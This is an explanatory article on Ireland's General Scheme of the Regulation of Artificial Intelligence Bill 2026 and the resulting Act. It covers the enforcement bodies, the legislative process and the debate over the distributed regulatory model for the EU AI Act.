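# Ireland's General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 and the law it became

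## What is the General Scheme, and why did Ireland need it?

The *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* ("the Scheme") is the outline of an Irish law for enforcing the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment published it on 4 February 2026. The Scheme led to the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 ("the 2026 Act"), which President Catherine Connolly signed on 21 July 2026. Almost all of the Act came into operation ten days later.

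Companies in Ireland already had to obey the EU AI Act, which binds directly in every member state and has applied in stages since February 2025, but Ireland lacked the means to enforce it. The 2026 Act sets up a coordinating body, the AI Office of Ireland, legally named Oifig IS na hÉireann (IS stands for *intleacht shaorga*, the Irish for artificial intelligence). It also equips existing regulators, including the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission, to supervise AI in their own fields and punish breaches.

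### Scheme, Bill and Act

Irish government legislation normally starts as a General Scheme, according to a minister's answer to parliament (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2021). The responsible department settles its policy and writes it up in numbered "heads" containing drafting instructions and explanatory notes. If the government approves the scheme, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel turns the heads into a Bill. A parliamentary committee also examines the scheme and can recommend changes before the wording is final, according to *Phase 4*, a Government of Ireland guide for civil servants.

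A Bill is a draft law before the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, which consists of the Dáil (lower house), the Seanad (upper house) and the President. It becomes an Act once both houses have passed it and the President has signed it. Some Acts still have no force until a minister brings them into operation, as the Houses of the Oireachtas explain in their guide to law-making. The 2026 Act was one of these, and the Department's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) set 31 July 2026 as the starting date for everything except two paragraphs of a definition in section 78, in the part on fines.

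The Scheme runs to 180 pages and 111 numbered heads, plus two extra ones, 10A and 40A. Head 7, a short example, opens with "To provide that" and instructs the drafters to let the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment appoint an "establishment day" for the AI Office of Ireland. According to the note underneath, the day should fall on or before 1 August 2026 so that the Office could start work in time to meet Ireland's EU obligations. The *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2026) repeats the instruction word for word in section 7 but omits the note. The Scheme never had legal force, but its notes remain the best record of why the Department wanted a given rule.

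### What the EU AI Act regulates

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four categories by the harm they could do. Most systems fall into the lowest category, such as spam filters. The Department's *Ministers Burke and Smyth welcome government approval of roadmap* (2025) states that these systems face no regulatory requirements. The next category carries a duty of openness. For example, a shop with a chatbot on its website must tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

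High-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are lawful but must meet strict requirements because they can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a product such as a toy, or because people use it in one of eight listed fields, which include employment, education and essential services. Above these are the prohibited practices, listed in Article 5. For instance, an employer may not use software to read employees' moods from their faces on video calls. Article 5 originally contained eight bans. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 EU law amending the EU AI Act, also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

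Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind popular chatbots. The European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and distinct from the Irish office, enforces them.

Most duties fall on either the *provider* or the *deployer* of a system. For software that ranks job applicants, the provider is the firm that develops it, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A hospital that uses the software to fill nursing posts is the deployer. The provider has the heavier duties. Before it may sell a high-risk system, it must assess the risks, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation and make sure that people can oversee the system in use. It must then put the system through a *conformity assessment*, a check before sale that the system meets those requirements. The provider may do this check itself for some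 systems, but an independent organisation, called a "notified body", must do it for others.

The law applies to companies outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market or if people in the EU use its output. It exempts AI used only for military, defence, national security or scientific research purposes.

### Why a binding EU law needed an Irish one

An EU directive normally needs a national law to carry it out, which is why Ireland passed the Criminal Law (Human Trafficking) (Amendment) Act 2013. An EU regulation automatically becomes part of the law of every member state, at the same time and in the same words. The EU AI Act is a regulation, so its ban on reading emotions at work applied to employers in Ireland from 2 February 2025 without any Irish legislation.

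Member states are responsible for enforcing the rules, including bans, for most AI systems. The Government of Ireland's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the web page that accompanied the Scheme, gives only one reason for legislating, which is that the duties apply directly but the provisions on supervising and enforcing them require national law. In *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a digest for members of the Oireachtas, parliamentary researchers Lynch and Davis (2026) list what each state must provide. The table shows these requirements alongside the Irish measures that met them.

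| What each state must supply | Article | Original EU deadline | Irish measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one market surveillance authority | 70 | 2 August 2025 | Designation regulations, July 2025 |
| At least one notifying authority | 28 and 70 | 2 August 2025 | Designation regulations, July 2025 |
| A single point of contact | 70 | 2 August 2025 | The Minister from July 2025; the AI Office of Ireland under the 2026 Act |
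| A list of bodies that protect fundamental rights | 77 | 2 November 2024 | Nine bodies, which section 53 of the 2026 Act now names |
| Rules on penalties | 99 | 2 August 2025 | The 2026 Act, July 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox | 57 | 2 August 2026, since postponed | Section 46 of the 2026 Act |

A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems in its field comply with the EU AI Act and acts when they do not. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent organisations that carry out conformity assessments. The single point of contact, which Article 70 requires to be a market surveillance authority, deals with the European Commission, other member states and the public. Each state must also give its authorities enough money, staff and technical skill.

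The fundamental rights bodies include the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission and the Ombudsman for Children. Article 77 of the EU AI Act lets them demand the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems when they need it for their work. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which developers build and test an AI system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The Act sets maximum penalties, which reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, and each state has to write the rules for imposing them.

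Ireland named its first authorities about a week before the deadline and produced its penalty rules almost a year after it. In between, the authorities had been designated but had little power to enforce the rules. The Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025) consist of six regulations and a schedule. They assign responsibilities to each body but include no power to inspect and no fines. Some of the bodies, most obviously the Data Protection Commission, had strong powers under older statutes, but those statutes dealt with other breaches. This gap is the strongest argument for the Scheme, and it makes the government's word "technical" sound too modest.

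### From the 2024 consultation to the Scheme

The Department, then the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment, issued its *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 21 May 2024, the day the EU formally adopted the AI Act. The main question was how Ireland should organise its authorities to implement the Act. According to the Department's *Public consultation on AI Act submissions received*, 62 organisations and individuals replied, including Microsoft, Mastercard, the trade union SIPTU and the Law Society.

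On 4 March 2025, the government chose a "distributed model", in which regulators that already know a sector also supervise AI in that sector, and named an initial eight. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, argued that this would make compliance easier for businesses. Spain had instead created a dedicated agency to supervise AI. An advantage of the Irish model is that a medical-device regulator, for example, understands medical devices better than a new AI agency would. But the model also requires many separate bodies to interpret the same difficult text in the same way, and none of the eight was responsible for making sure that they did.

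The March decision left that job to a "lead regulator" that the government would name later. On 22 July 2025, the government decided to create a new central authority for the role, which would coordinate the others, act as single point of contact and keep a pool of technical experts that all of them could use. That month it also agreed to add five more market surveillance authorities to the list.

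Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, signed the designation regulations three days after the second decision. They made the Minister the single point of contact for the time being. In September the Department announced 15 competent authorities, and in *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025) it counted Ireland among the first six member states to have designated theirs. In the same announcement, the Department promised a national AI office by 2 August 2026.

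The Scheme took longer than planned. Arthur Cox's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's tracker of pending legislation, recorded the official timetable as of June 2025, under which the Scheme would go to the government in the third quarter of that year and the Bill would appear in the first quarter of 2026. The public saw the Scheme in February 2026 and the Bill in June. In November 2025, while the Scheme was being drafted, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the EU regulation that the Scheme was meant to enforce. The Scheme ends with an annex about that proposal.

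### Does the Irish law add duties for companies?

The government has maintained throughout that the legislation adds no duties to those in the EU AI Act. In February 2025 the Department published an "SME Test", an assessment of the effects on small and medium-sized firms, in which it promised that national legislation would neither add to nor alter those duties. The Department's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) described the Bill as a "technical implementing measure" that adds nothing to the Act's obligations, and *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) repeated this description once the Bill had become law.

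The statement is accurate for making, selling and using AI. The 2026 Act has no Irish list of prohibited practices and no Irish test for what counts as high-risk. Section 2 gives its terms the meaning they have in the EU AI Act, so a provider in Dublin has the same obligations for its product as a provider in Lisbon. Lynch and Davis also conclude that the obligations on providers and deployers were already in Irish law. Head 111 of the Scheme might have been an exception. It proposed a levy to fund the competent authorities, which would have been a new cost if the companies they supervise had to pay it. The 2026 Act does not provide for a levy.

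The law does change the consequences of non-compliance. A market surveillance authority's inspectors can now serve a contravention notice (section 71) or a prohibition notice (section 72). Other sections cover the seizure of unsafe products, forfeiture orders and notices to remove content that poses a serious risk. The law also provides for administrative fines and, for some conduct, criminal prosecution. The Scheme already had the two kinds of notice, in Heads 55 and 56, and penalties for ignoring them, in Head 57, but it had no separate heads for seizure, forfeiture or the removal of content.

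Article 99 of the EU AI Act required Ireland to lay down penalties of some kind, so fines were not Ireland's own addition. But the Act leaves each state a good deal of choice about the form of penalties, and Ireland decided to add criminal offences.

Other duties arise only once an authority takes an interest in a company. A firm that receives a notice must comply with it or appeal under section 77. Under section 95, a firm must not give false or misleading information to an adjudicator, the independent decision-maker who finds whether an infringement occurred and sets any fine. The 2026 Act created the adjudicators, so this duty cannot have existed before it. Such duties are ordinary in enforcement law, and a company that stays out of trouble may never face them, but they are new obligations that the Department's formula leaves out. The employer in Cork who reads moods from video calls was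 breaking the law in March 2025 just as much as in August 2026, but Irish law has had a procedure for fining breaches of the EU AI Act only since 31 July 2026.

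## How did the Scheme become law?

The Scheme, an outline for a Bill, became law in five and a half months. For most of that time, a parliamentary committee held hearings on it while the government turned it into a full Bill. The Dáil finished with the Bill 11 days after it was published, and it was signed 21 days later.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 January | The Minister refers the Scheme to a parliamentary committee |
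| 4 February | The Department publishes the Scheme; the committee holds its first hearing |
| March | The committee invites written submissions |
| 15 April, 6 May and 13 May | The committee holds three more hearings |
| 17 June | The government approves the Bill for publication |
| 19 June | The Bill appears |
| 24 June | The Dáil completes Second Stage |
| 30 June | The Dáil completes all its remaining stages |
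| 1 July | The Seanad completes Second Stage |
| 21 July | President Connolly signs the Bill |

### The committee hearings

Peter Burke, the Minister, sent the Scheme to the Joint Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, which has members from both houses. The committee was to examine the outline, a step called pre-legislative scrutiny. It held its first hearing on the day the Department published the Scheme, so the public could not study it beforehand. It held the second ten weeks later.

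In between, the committee asked individuals and organisations for written submissions, as reported in Irish Legal News' *Oireachtas committee seeks views on AI and data bills*. According to Lynch and Davis, it wanted views on how Ireland should regulate AI, on the role of the AI Office and on the effects on businesses, workers, consumers and public services. It also asked for views on safeguards for people's rights and for practical improvements to the text. The committee had little say over how to regulate AI, because the EU AI Act had already settled most of it. The AI Office was a better subject for submissions, because the Act does not require a country to have one and Ireland could design it largely as it liked.

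The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) gave evidence on 13 May. As one of the nine fundamental rights bodies, it had a direct interest in how the new authorities would work. In a press release from the same day, *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026), IHREC supported legislation but thought that the Scheme risked creating an oversight system without enough independence.

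Albert Dolan, a TD (member of the Dáil) for Fianna Fáil, one of the governing parties, looked at the Scheme from the point of view of businesses. Videoparlament's *Albert Dolan* (2026), a summary on an unofficial website of parliamentary recordings, covers his speech of 6 May, the date of the third hearing. Dolan wanted businesses to have a single point of entry to the system, and regulators to have matching powers and more formal ways of working together. Otherwise, he argued, there could be gaps that no regulator took responsibility for. He also considered the regulatory sandbox essential for smaller firms.

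IHREC, a human rights body, was concerned about coherence, while Dolan, a TD worried about red tape, was concerned about gaps. Both concerns point to the weakness of the distributed model, in which many regulators share one law.

A second committee, the Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, was working on the same questions. Its interim report of 9 June made 39 recommendations and called for an AI Office outside any government department, according to Foxxe Labs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). The government approved the Bill eight days later, leaving little time to redraft it in response.

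### The Data Bill

Burke had sent the Enterprise Committee both the AI Scheme and the General Scheme of the Data Bill 2025, on data governance, on 28 January. According to an accompanying letter, the Minister meant to combine the two into one Bill during drafting. The committee therefore considered both at the same hearings, but ran a separate public consultation on each.

The government's legislation programme for summer 2026 still included the merged measure, under the title "Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill and Non-Personal Data Bill 2026", and marked it for priority publication. But the Bill that appeared on 19 June contained none of the data provisions. Lynch and Davis record the change without giving a reason. The government may well have dropped the provisions to save time, since the EU date of 2 August was six weeks away and a Bill about AI alone was quicker to finish, but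 that is a guess. The committee had spent some of its limited time on provisions that the 2026 Act does not contain.

### What the government published

The Bill had 139 sections in ten Parts, with four schedules. The order of the Parts is a useful guide to the law:

- Part 1 contains definitions and other preliminaries.
- Part 2 creates the AI Office of Ireland and its board.
- Part 3 makes the Office the single point of contact and deals with sandboxes, real-world testing and a register of AI systems.
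- Part 4 deals with the market surveillance authorities and other competent authorities.
- Part 5 covers supervision and enforcement, including inspections and notices.
- Part 6 covers adjudication and administrative fines.
- Part 7 covers criminal penalties.
- Parts 8 and 9 adapt the system for the Central Bank and for the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, which use procedures of their own.
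- Part 10 makes smaller changes to the laws on communications regulation and freedom of information.

Members needed several other texts to follow the Bill, because it gives effect to an EU regulation of almost 150 pages, relies on the 2025 designation regulations to identify the authorities, and amends four older Irish Acts, the earliest from 1942.

### The Dáil and the Seanad

Members debate a Bill's general principles at Second Stage. At Committee Stage, they go through the text section by section and vote on amendments. At Report Stage, they can amend it further, but within narrower limits, and a final vote follows.

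Niamh Smyth, the junior minister, opened the Second Stage debate in the Dáil. The Anglo Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026) reported that she presented the Bill as a way to protect people from discrimination and manipulation by AI while supporting innovation. She repeated the government's position that the Bill added nothing to companies' obligations. She also explained that the government was in a hurry because Ireland had to have its system of supervision and enforcement in place by 2 August 2026.

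Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, supported the Bill. Its TD Rose Conway-Walsh welcomed the new AI Office but argued that its value would depend on its independence, staff and money, according to the transcript in Videoparlament's *Rose Conway-Walsh* (2026). She wanted the board to include expertise in computer science, human rights and equality law, workers' rights, consumer protection and civil society. She also warned against any conflict between the State's use and promotion of AI and its duty to regulate it.

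Much of the speech was about jobs. Conway-Walsh cited 720 redundancies at the outsourcing firm Covalen, and an estimate by the Economic and Social Research Institute and the Department of Finance that AI could displace about 7% of jobs in Ireland. She asked for a national strategy on AI and employment, and for early help for small firms. The Dáil could have written a rule about the board's expertise into the Bill, but an amendment to a law on market surveillance would not have met most of her other requests, which were matters for budgets and government policy.

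On 30 June the Dáil took Committee Stage and all remaining stages in one sitting. The Oireachtas' *Order of Business* (2026) proposed at most two hours for this, or about 52 seconds per section. It proposed up to two hours and 25 minutes the following day for statements on Ireland's presidency of the Council of the EU.

The timetable also provided for what Irish politicians call a guillotine. If members had not finished when the two hours ran out, the chair would put a single question to the house covering all the remaining business. That question could include only amendments that the Minister had tabled or accepted. For example, if the house had reached only section 40 when time ran out, the Dáil would not have voted separately on any opposition amendment to section 116, on the nomination of adjudicators, unless the Minister had accepted it. Two other Bills, on a strategic gas reserve and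 on passenger numbers at Dublin Airport, had the same time limit and closing procedure that day.

The Dáil finished that day, according to the Chartered Governance Institute's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), and the Seanad completed its own Second Stage on 1 July, the day Ireland's EU presidency began. The Bill kept its structure. Sections 7, 53, 71, 72 and 95 cover the same subjects in the Bill and the Act, so any changes were too small to affect the numbering. Connolly signed the Bill on 21 July, and nearly all of it was in operation by 31 July, two days before the EU date.

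### Was the Bill rushed?

The Bill appeared on a Friday and the Dáil debated it the following Wednesday. In their briefing for members, Lynch and Davis say that they lacked the time to analyse every provision and had to cut back a planned detailed comparison with how other member states govern AI. The briefing is dated 23 June, so members had at most a day to read it before the debate.

Two other documents were missing. The Enterprise Committee had not published its report on the Scheme, or the results of its consultation, although its last hearing was almost six weeks earlier. There also appeared to be no public regulatory impact analysis, in which a department sets out the costs and benefits of a proposed law and its alternatives. The Department's SME Test, published in February 2025, dealt with the EU AI Act. It came out a year before the Scheme, so it could not cover choices that Ireland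 made later, such as which conduct to treat as a crime. Even if both missing documents had been published in July, they would have been too late for the Dáil.

The missing committee report matters most for the powers that had no heads of their own in the Scheme, such as seizure and forfeiture. The committee's witnesses had no draft of these powers to examine, and the Dáil had 11 days to consider them. The provisions that were in the Scheme had been public since February, so anyone could have studied and criticised them for four months.

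The government did have a real EU deadline of 2 August, which Conway-Walsh, speaking for the opposition, also treated as an obligation. Ireland still had no way to fine breaches of the Article 5 bans, and the Dáil normally rises in mid-July and returns in September, so a Bill that missed the summer would have left that gap open for months longer. The government also had a political motive, because a country that chairs meetings of EU ministers has an obvious interest in not being late with an EU law. When the government approved the Bill, both ministers linked it to the EU presidency in statements published by the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, and Burke hoped for its "swift passage".

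By the end of June, the 2 August 2026 deadline was less pressing than it had been in February, because the EU had just postponed the rules that made it so important. The Council of the EU approved the Digital Omnibus on AI on 29 June, the day before the Dáil's two-hour session, which moved the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties still due to start in August were mostly about transparency, and the penalty rules were already almost a year late.

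The government had also known the date since 2024, because it was in the EU AI Act. It had once planned to publish the Bill by the end of March 2026, which would have given the Oireachtas about four months instead of six weeks. Most of the lost time went on preparing the Scheme and drafting the Bill, and some went on the committee's ten-week pause between hearings. There was a good case for passing the law before the summer, mainly because the bans had gone so long without a penalty. But that does not excuse the two-hour limit, which cut the Dáil's scrutiny of the text to make up for delays that had mostly happened elsewhere.

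## Which Irish bodies enforce the EU AI Act?

Fifteen public bodies enforce the EU AI Act in Ireland. Thirteen are market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems that companies sell or use. Four are notifying authorities, which approve the organisations that assess systems before sale. The Health Products Regulatory Authority (HPRA) and the Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg) do both jobs.

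Under the distributed model, each of the 15 authorities oversees AI in the field it already covered, such as banking or toy safety. The AI Office of Ireland coordinates them but is not one of the 15. The Scheme would have made it a market surveillance authority too, according to the law firm Matheson's summary, *Irish Government publishes General Scheme of AI Bill*. Another law firm, William Fry, pointed out that the Bill dropped that role.

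### How each body got its field

The EU AI Act limited the government's choice of regulators. Section A of Annex I to the Act lists 12 EU product-safety laws, on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under Article 74(3), the authority that already enforces one of these laws also supervises AI in the products it covers, unless the member state opts out. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment explains in its note to Head 38 of the Scheme that Ireland did not opt out, so six product regulators became AI regulators by default. The Commission for Railway Regulation is among them because it already checks cableways.

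The EU AI Act also names financial supervisors as the authorities for AI in financial services (Article 74(6)) and data protection authorities for much of the AI in policing, border control and the courts (Article 74(8)). Ireland gave these roles to the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission, respectively. The government had more discretion elsewhere, and it chose five more bodies. Four were given other high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment. The fifth, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, was given the job of enforcing transparency duties and some of the bans for online platforms and broadcasters.

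Those five were not designated in law until 2026. On 16 September 2025, Niamh Smyth welcomed 15 "newly designated authorities" to a meeting of the National AI Implementation Committee, the forum where they prepared for the new system (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, 2025). But the designation regulations of July 2025 had named only ten. The *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* added the other five (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, 2026). According to the Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up*, the list changed only after the 2026 Act came into operation, more than ten months after that meeting.

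The table lists all 15 bodies. The product fields and notifying roles come from the 2025 regulations, in the Irish Statute Book, and from the underlying product laws. The table follows the February 2026 Scheme in allocating the bans in Article 5, the transparency duties in Article 50 and the uses in Annex III. "Annex I" means Section A of that annex.

| Body | Field | Provisions of the EU AI Act | Role |
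|---|---|---|---|
| Central Bank of Ireland | Financial services that it regulates | Article 74(6); Article 5; Annex III, point 5 | Market surveillance |
| Coimisiún na Meán (media regulator) | Online platforms, audiovisual media, radio | Article 50; parts of Article 5 | Market surveillance |
| Commission for Communications Regulation | Radio equipment; digital infrastructure | Annex I, point 6; Annex III, point 2 | Both |
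| Commission for Railway Regulation | Cableways | Annex I, point 8 | Market surveillance |
| Commission for Regulation of Utilities | Water, gas, heating and electricity supply | Annex III, point 2 | Market surveillance |
| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | Toys; protective equipment and gas appliances for the home | Annex I, points 2, 9 and 10 | Market surveillance |
| Data Protection Commission | Policing, borders and justice; some other uses | Article 74(8); parts of Article 5 and Annex III | Market surveillance |
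| Health and Safety Authority | Machinery, lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres; non-domestic protective equipment and gas appliances | Annex I, points 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10 | Market surveillance |
| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Medical devices, including laboratory tests | Annex I, points 11 and 12 | Both |
| Health Service Executive | Essential public health services; emergency triage | Annex III, point 5 | Market surveillance |
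| Marine Survey Office | Recreational boats and personal watercraft | Annex I, point 3 | Market surveillance |
| National Transport Authority | Road traffic | Annex III, point 2 | Market surveillance |
| Workplace Relations Commission | Recruitment and employment | Annex III, point 4; Article 5(1)(f) at work | Market surveillance |
| Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Approving assessors for seven product laws | Article 28; Annex I, points 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10 | Notifying |
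| Minister for Transport | Approving assessors for boats and cableways | Article 28; Annex I, points 3 and 8 | Notifying |

For some products, the regulator depends on the customer. The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission regulates a gas heater with AI controls if it is for homes, and the Health and Safety Authority regulates it if it is for factories.

The Health and Safety Authority has already lost part of its AI work. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the EU AI Act, so some of the Act's duties no longer apply to machinery, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit how far the Act applies to the other products in Section A, where product law already has specific rules on AI. The product regulators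 may therefore have less to do than the table indicates.

### The notifying authorities

A notifying authority deals with notified bodies and rarely examines AI systems directly. For example, an Irish laboratory that wanted to assess AI in lifts would apply to the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment.

The Scheme had a Part on notifying authorities (Heads 107 to 110), which covered their functions, powers, independence and duty of confidentiality. The 2026 Act has no such Part, probably because the EU AI Act already sets most of these rules directly.

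The 2025 regulations name notifying authorities only for the 12 product laws. Some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can also need a notified body, although they come under Annex III rather than a product law. A developer in Ireland can use a notified body from another member state, so the omission should not keep anyone off the market, but an Irish laboratory that wanted to assess these systems would have no obvious authority to apply to.

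### The nine fundamental rights bodies

Section 53 of the 2026 Act lists nine bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the Minister can add others:

- An Coimisiún Toghcháin, the electoral commission
- Coimisiún na Meán
- the Data Protection Commission
- the Environmental Protection Agency
- the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman
- the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission
- the Ombudsman
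- the Ombudsman for Children
- the Office of the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces

Only Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission are also market surveillance authorities. The other seven cannot fine a company under the EU AI Act or order it to withdraw a system, but they can find out how a high-risk system works. For example, if the Ombudsman for Children suspects that software for allocating school places treats disabled children unfairly, the Ombudsman can demand the system's documentation, and must tell the market surveillance authority that it has done so. If the documents are not enough to show whether the treatment is unfair, the Ombudsman can ask that authority, with reasons, to have the system tested.

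William Fry's *Ireland designates nine authorities to safeguard fundamental rights* lists technical testing among these bodies' powers, but they can only request it. Under section 59 of the 2026 Act, the market surveillance authority must consider the request and reply with the action it proposes. It must organise a test only if it has proposed one. Article 77(3) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is worded more firmly: the authority "shall organise the testing". A rights body whose request was refused could argue that the EU wording prevails.

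### Three systems and their regulators

Suppose an employer buys CV-screening software that ranks applicants for a warehouse job. Recruitment is in point 4 of Annex III, so the regulator is the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC), which also hears ordinary employment disputes. The WRC's *WRC Role under EU AI Act* explains that a rejected applicant could complain to it in two ways. A discrimination complaint concerns the applicant's own case, while a complaint under the EU AI Act can lead the WRC to examine the system but brings the applicant no compensation.

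According to the same guide, the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) expects further legislation "in the coming months" to provide its supervision and enforcement powers under the EU AI Act. Yet section 68 of the 2026 Act already lets every designated market surveillance authority appoint inspectors, and the WRC confirms that it is one. The guide does not explain which powers are missing. There is time to fix the problem for CV screening, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. The ban on reading emotions at work, which the WRC is also responsible for, is more urgent because it already applies, including to the employer in Cork who reads moods from video calls.

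If a bank uses an AI credit-scoring model to predict which mortgage applicants will repay, the model is high-risk under point 5 of Annex III. The Central Bank supervises the model because the bank uses it to provide a financial service, and can examine it as part of its existing work on how banks lend. The Central Bank has its own procedure for fines.

If a phone company uses a similar model to decide who gets a contract, the Central Bank is not the regulator. The Scheme makes the Central Bank responsible for point 5 of Annex III only for financial services that it regulates, and a phone contract is not one. The Data Protection Commission is the most likely regulator because its remit includes "certain parts" of Annex III, but the Scheme does not specify which parts.

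If a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans, EU medical device law already covers the product, so the Health Products Regulatory Authority (HPRA) supervises the AI too. The HPRA approves and monitors the Irish notified bodies that assess such devices before sale, and it can investigate the software once it is on the market. Section 57 of the 2026 Act also requires that the HPRA be told about serious incidents involving high-risk AI in medical devices. The distributed model works especially well here because it would make little sense to separate faults in the AI from faults in the device.

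### What happens when two regulators are responsible?

Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is high-risk under point 5 of Annex III, and the Scheme assigns emergency triage to the Health Service Executive (HSE). But software that guides medical decisions is often also a medical device, and the HPRA regulates those. If the software repeatedly ranked heart-attack patients last, both bodies could investigate, or each could leave it to the other.

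Section 63 of the 2026 Act, published by the Houses of the Oireachtas, lets authorities settle overlapping responsibilities in advance through a written cooperation agreement. The agreement must allow each side to give the other information it needs, and to hold back when satisfied that the other is dealing with the matter. For example, the HPRA and the HSE could agree that the HPRA investigates faults in triage software while the HSE examines how hospitals use it. They would have to send the agreement to the ministers concerned within a month and publish it online. Market surveillance authorities can also make agreements with the AI Office, the fundamental rights bodies, the police and the tax authority, among others.

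Section 63 does not require anyone to make an agreement, and it does not specify who decides if two authorities both want a case or both refuse it. An agreement also does not protect companies from a second regulator. If the HSE served a notice in a case that it had agreed to leave to the HPRA, the notice would still be valid. That rule is reasonable, since a company should not escape an order about dangerous software through an administrative mistake by two public bodies, but it makes the agreements depend on goodwill.

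Under section 61, anyone can complain to the AI Office without first working out which authority is responsible. The Office makes an initial assessment and can pass the complaint to the right authority, in which case it must tell the complainant in writing. An authority that receives a complaint can investigate it, send it to another authority, dismiss it as trivial or made in bad faith, or take no further action. Section 61 does not require the authority to tell the complainant which of these it chose.

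This partly provides the single point of entry that the TD Albert Dolan asked for at the committee hearings. The Workplace Relations Commission already directs AI Act queries and complaints to the AI Office's forms. But a company with several AI systems still has to deal with several regulators once a case begins.

### Is it better to have many regulators or one?

Supporters of the distributed model mostly appeal to expertise. Mondaq's *Ireland publishes blueprint for national AI enforcement*, a legal commentary, says existing regulators have the knowledge to understand how AI works in their own sectors, while Matheson more cautiously hopes that they do. Smyth's argument that the model makes compliance easier also has some force, since a bank that already talks to the Central Bank every week may well prefer not to start again with an unfamiliar regulator.

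*Who is going to regulate AI in Ireland?*, by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, warns by contrast of a complex system in which several bodies scrutinise one organisation. A private hospital, for example, could face the HPRA over its diagnostic software, the WRC over its recruitment tool and the Data Protection Commission over patient records. Smyth's argument works for a company whose AI stays within one sector, but is much weaker for one that uses AI throughout its business.

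The Irish Times (2026) headlined an editorial "Ireland is spreading the burden widely" on 10 August, ten days after the Act came into operation. The burden is also spread unevenly. The Scheme's allocation names no authority for education, one of the eight fields in Annex III, or for decisions on welfare payments, which belong to point 5. Both may be among the "certain parts" of Annex III that go to the Data Protection Commission. In that case, data protection specialists would have to judge whether exam-marking software is accurate and whether teachers can properly oversee it. That may be workable, but it would not draw on sector knowledge, which was the main reason for having so many regulators.

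The HSE runs Ireland's public health service, so in emergency triage it would supervise AI that its own hospitals use. Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. Rose Conway-Walsh warned the Dáil about this kind of conflict of interest, and the HSE's is the clearest among the 15 bodies. An agreement letting the HPRA lead on triage software would help, at least where the software is a medical device.

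The case for the model is good in product safety and finance, where EU law pointed to it anyway. It is weaker for the other uses in Annex III, where the government made its own choices. Those uses include many of the decisions that people worry about most, such as who gets a job or a welfare payment.

### How other member states do it

The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) was the first dedicated AI agency in any member state. According to Lynch and Davis, AESIA is a market surveillance authority, Spain's single point of contact and a source of support for small firms and start-ups. Ireland's AI Office is also a single point of contact and supports small firms and start-ups, but it is not a market surveillance authority. An agency that combines all three roles can settle many disputes about who acts by an internal decision, whereas Irish authorities need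 an agreement. Such an agency also has to learn about each sector in which it works.

Ireland and Spain differ less than they seem to, because the EU AI Act's preference for existing product and financial regulators applies to both. A state with a specialist agency may still need a medical-device regulator to supervise medical AI.

France announced a National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence (INESIA) in January 2025. Lynch and Davis note that it brings together existing bodies that assess AI and its safety, without creating a new legal entity. INESIA is closer to Ireland's shared pool of experts than to AESIA, since its purpose is to evaluate AI and not to police companies.

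Neither approach was obviously quicker to set up. Euronews (2025) reported that by mid-September 2025 only seven of the 27 member states had a single point of contact on the European Commission's public list: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. It is too early to compare results because most of the high-risk duties have not started yet.

### Staff and money

There appear to be no public figures for how many people the sectoral regulators have working on AI, or how much they can spend on it. Article 70(3) of the EU AI Act requires each authority to have enough staff "permanently available" who between them understand AI technology, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant standards and law. Ireland must also report regularly to the European Commission on its authorities' money and staff, a task the Scheme gave to the AI Office,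 so the government will have to collect the figures even if it does not publish them.

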